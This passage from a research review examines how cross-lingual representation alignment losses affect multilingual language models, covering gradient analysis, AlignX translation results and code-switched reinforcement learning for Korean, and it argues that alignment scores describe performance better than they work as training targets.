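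The token loss, used alone, made retrieval much worse. The share of Kazakh and English sentences with their translation among the five nearest candidates fell by 67 percentage points on average, and the share for Japanese, Korean and Hindi fell by about 50. Task accuracy dropped far less. After full fine-tuning on English examples, it was about 3 points lower on topic classification and less than 1 point lower on part-of-speech tagging, though the fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage.

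Their explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the list of changes to a model's weights that would raise a loss fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the model takes a small step of size η to reduce the alignment loss, the effect on the task loss is approximately

change in task loss ≈ −η × (g_task · g_align)

where g_task and g_align are the two gradients. If they point the same way, the step helps the task. If they are at right angles, the step makes almost no difference to it, and if they point in opposite directions, the step does harm. Veitsman and colleagues measured the cosine between the two. For topic classification it ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, with most values positive. For parts of speech it was mostly zero or slightly negative.

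Alignment training often changes the model in ways that have little to do with the task. We would expect values near zero from two unrelated objectives in a model with 270 million parameters, so these values are better evidence that the objectives are unrelated than that they conflict, which is what the researchers had predicted.

However, the gradients do not explain which versions did well. The average cosine between the alignment and topic-task gradients was 0.14 with the sentence loss alone and about 0.01 with the fill-in-the-word objective added. Yet both versions gained 12 points on average when only the last layer was trained, and close to nothing when the whole model was. The measurements also come from one small encoder and one family of alignment losses.

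Nguyen and colleagues provide some support for another part of the account, that an objective helps most when it works on the same kind of unit as the task. Matching individual words instead of whole sentences raised XLM-R's part-of-speech tagging accuracy from 69.1 to 71.3 and multilingual BERT's from 66.9 to 70.3, with smaller gains on inference.

### How much of a gain comes from the alignment loss

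Alignment training is usually combined with other training, which may account for most of the improvement. *AlignX* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained five decoders on translations in ten languages and then on general instructions. The translation stage included a contrastive loss at a middle layer. It also included a loss at the last layer that trains a small classifier to tell whether two sentences are in the same language, so that the model would still keep its output languages separate.

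The paper's main comparison is with the untrained starting models. It also includes a control that used the same data and both training stages but not the two extra losses. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over all translation directions among the ten languages. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Model | Starting model | Same data, no extra losses | With the extra losses |
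|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.16 | 11.93 | 12.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.44 | 14.11 | 14.04 |
| Llama 1 7B | 4.86 | 8.47 | 8.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.76 | 11.55 | 12.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.32 | 20.94 | 20.75 |

The full method scored 3.1 points higher than the starting models on average, but only 0.25 higher than the control. The control scored slightly higher on Mistral and Llama 3. Extending the method to 51 languages raised Llama 3's score to 21.94, but there was no control with the same 51 languages, so the extra text may explain that gain too.

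A smaller experiment with Llama 1 on five European languages shows why the second loss, the language classifier, was necessary. With the contrastive loss alone, 12.6% of translations came out in the wrong language, compared with 4.9% with the classifier alone and 4.2% with both. Pulling the languages together in the middle layers can evidently interfere with separating them again at the end, and a retrieval score would not measure this.

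Translation between languages other than English scored 21.2 BLEU with both losses and 20.0 without the contrastive loss. On multiple-choice tests of common sense and inference, removing the contrastive loss changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

### Better answers without an alignment loss

Alignment can also rise when nobody trains for it. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve small models' Korean in medicine and cybersecurity, where most source texts are in English. They blanked out a phrase in each English passage and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for picking the missing phrase from nine options.

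The researchers varied only the language of the questions. They trained some models on English questions, some on Korean translations and some on a mixture of the two. They also trained others on code-switched questions, which mix languages within a question, such as an English passage with Korean phrases or Korean answer options. The table gives average accuracy on three cybersecurity tests for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters.

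| Practice questions | Korean tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning only | 50.2% | 64.9% |
| English | 54.6% | 67.0% |
| Korean | 58.5% | 67.8% |
| English and Korean separately | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Both languages, plus code-switched questions | 61.5% | 68.3% |

Over three random starting points, the code-switched model averaged 61.5% in Korean (standard deviation 0.2), and the Korean-only model averaged 58.7% (standard deviation 0.4). Gains on medical questions were smaller, at about half a point to one point over the next-best version. The code-switched model answered 34.8% of the cybersecurity questions correctly in both languages, compared with 29.2% for the model that saw the two languages separately.

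To see whether the model's representations had changed, the researchers ran 500 pairs of English and Korean questions from the CyberMetric test through the SmolLM3 versions. They took the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's reasoning and computed ANC and a cosine similarity after subtracting each language's average vector. Similarity rose in the middle layers in every version. It was highest in the code-switched model, especially in layers 12 to 24 of 36.

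Higher alignment accompanied better Korean, as a descriptive measure should, but it is not clear that the alignment caused the improvement. On CyberMetric, the test Park and colleagues used to measure alignment, the code-switched model was no more accurate than the Korean-only model. They scored 80.0% and 80.2% respectively, and were level when averaged over the three runs. Park and colleagues also focused on layers 12 to 24 partly because the versions differed most there, which exaggerates the contrast between them.

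### The same score as a description and as a target

A simple model shows why a score can predict performance well across languages and still be a poor thing to train on. Suppose performance in a language is

P = cA + bD + error

where A is the alignment score, D is the amount and quality of what the model has learned from text in that language, c is the effect of alignment itself and b is the effect of everything else. If a researcher plots P against A across languages and fits a line, its expected slope is

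c + b × cov(A, D) / var(A)

The second term is large when alignment and learning increase together, as they usually do. Training that raises A without changing D changes P by c for each unit of A, regardless of the fitted line's slope.

Liu and Niehues's results give a rough idea of how far apart the two can be. Before the alignment loss was applied, Llama was 18.5 percentage points ahead of Qwen in retrieval and 6.7 points ahead in F1 on the new languages, or 0.36 points of F1 per point of retrieval. When the alignment loss raised Llama's retrieval, F1 rose by only 0.04 points per point. The first ratio comes from two models that differ in many other ways. The second may still overstate c, because the alignment steps also gave the model practice with weak languages. Still, an eightfold gap would be hard to explain if retrieval accuracy measured competence directly.

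The same problem affects any formula that turns a score into an expected accuracy. For a model with 88% accuracy in English, the consistent line for MEXA scores would predict a gain of 21 points in a language if alignment training raised its MEXA score by 0.34, about as much as retrieval rose in Llama. Most languages gained far less in the experiments, although the tasks were different. Researchers fitted and checked such lines on models that, as far as is known, had not been trained to match translations, so the relation need not hold for models that have.

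Raising alignment on purpose changes how well the score predicts a model's other abilities, even when the score is computed on new sentences. After training on short everyday sentences in German and English, Llama's retrieval improved on FLORES in 20 languages, so the gain extends well beyond the training text. The score still measures how well the model matches translations.

The distinction is similar to the one between alignment and transfer in the tokeniser experiment by von Rad and colleagues. Anyone who uses published alignment scores to estimate ability in untested languages needs to know whether the developer trained the model with an alignment loss. If so, only tests in those languages can show whether the training helped.
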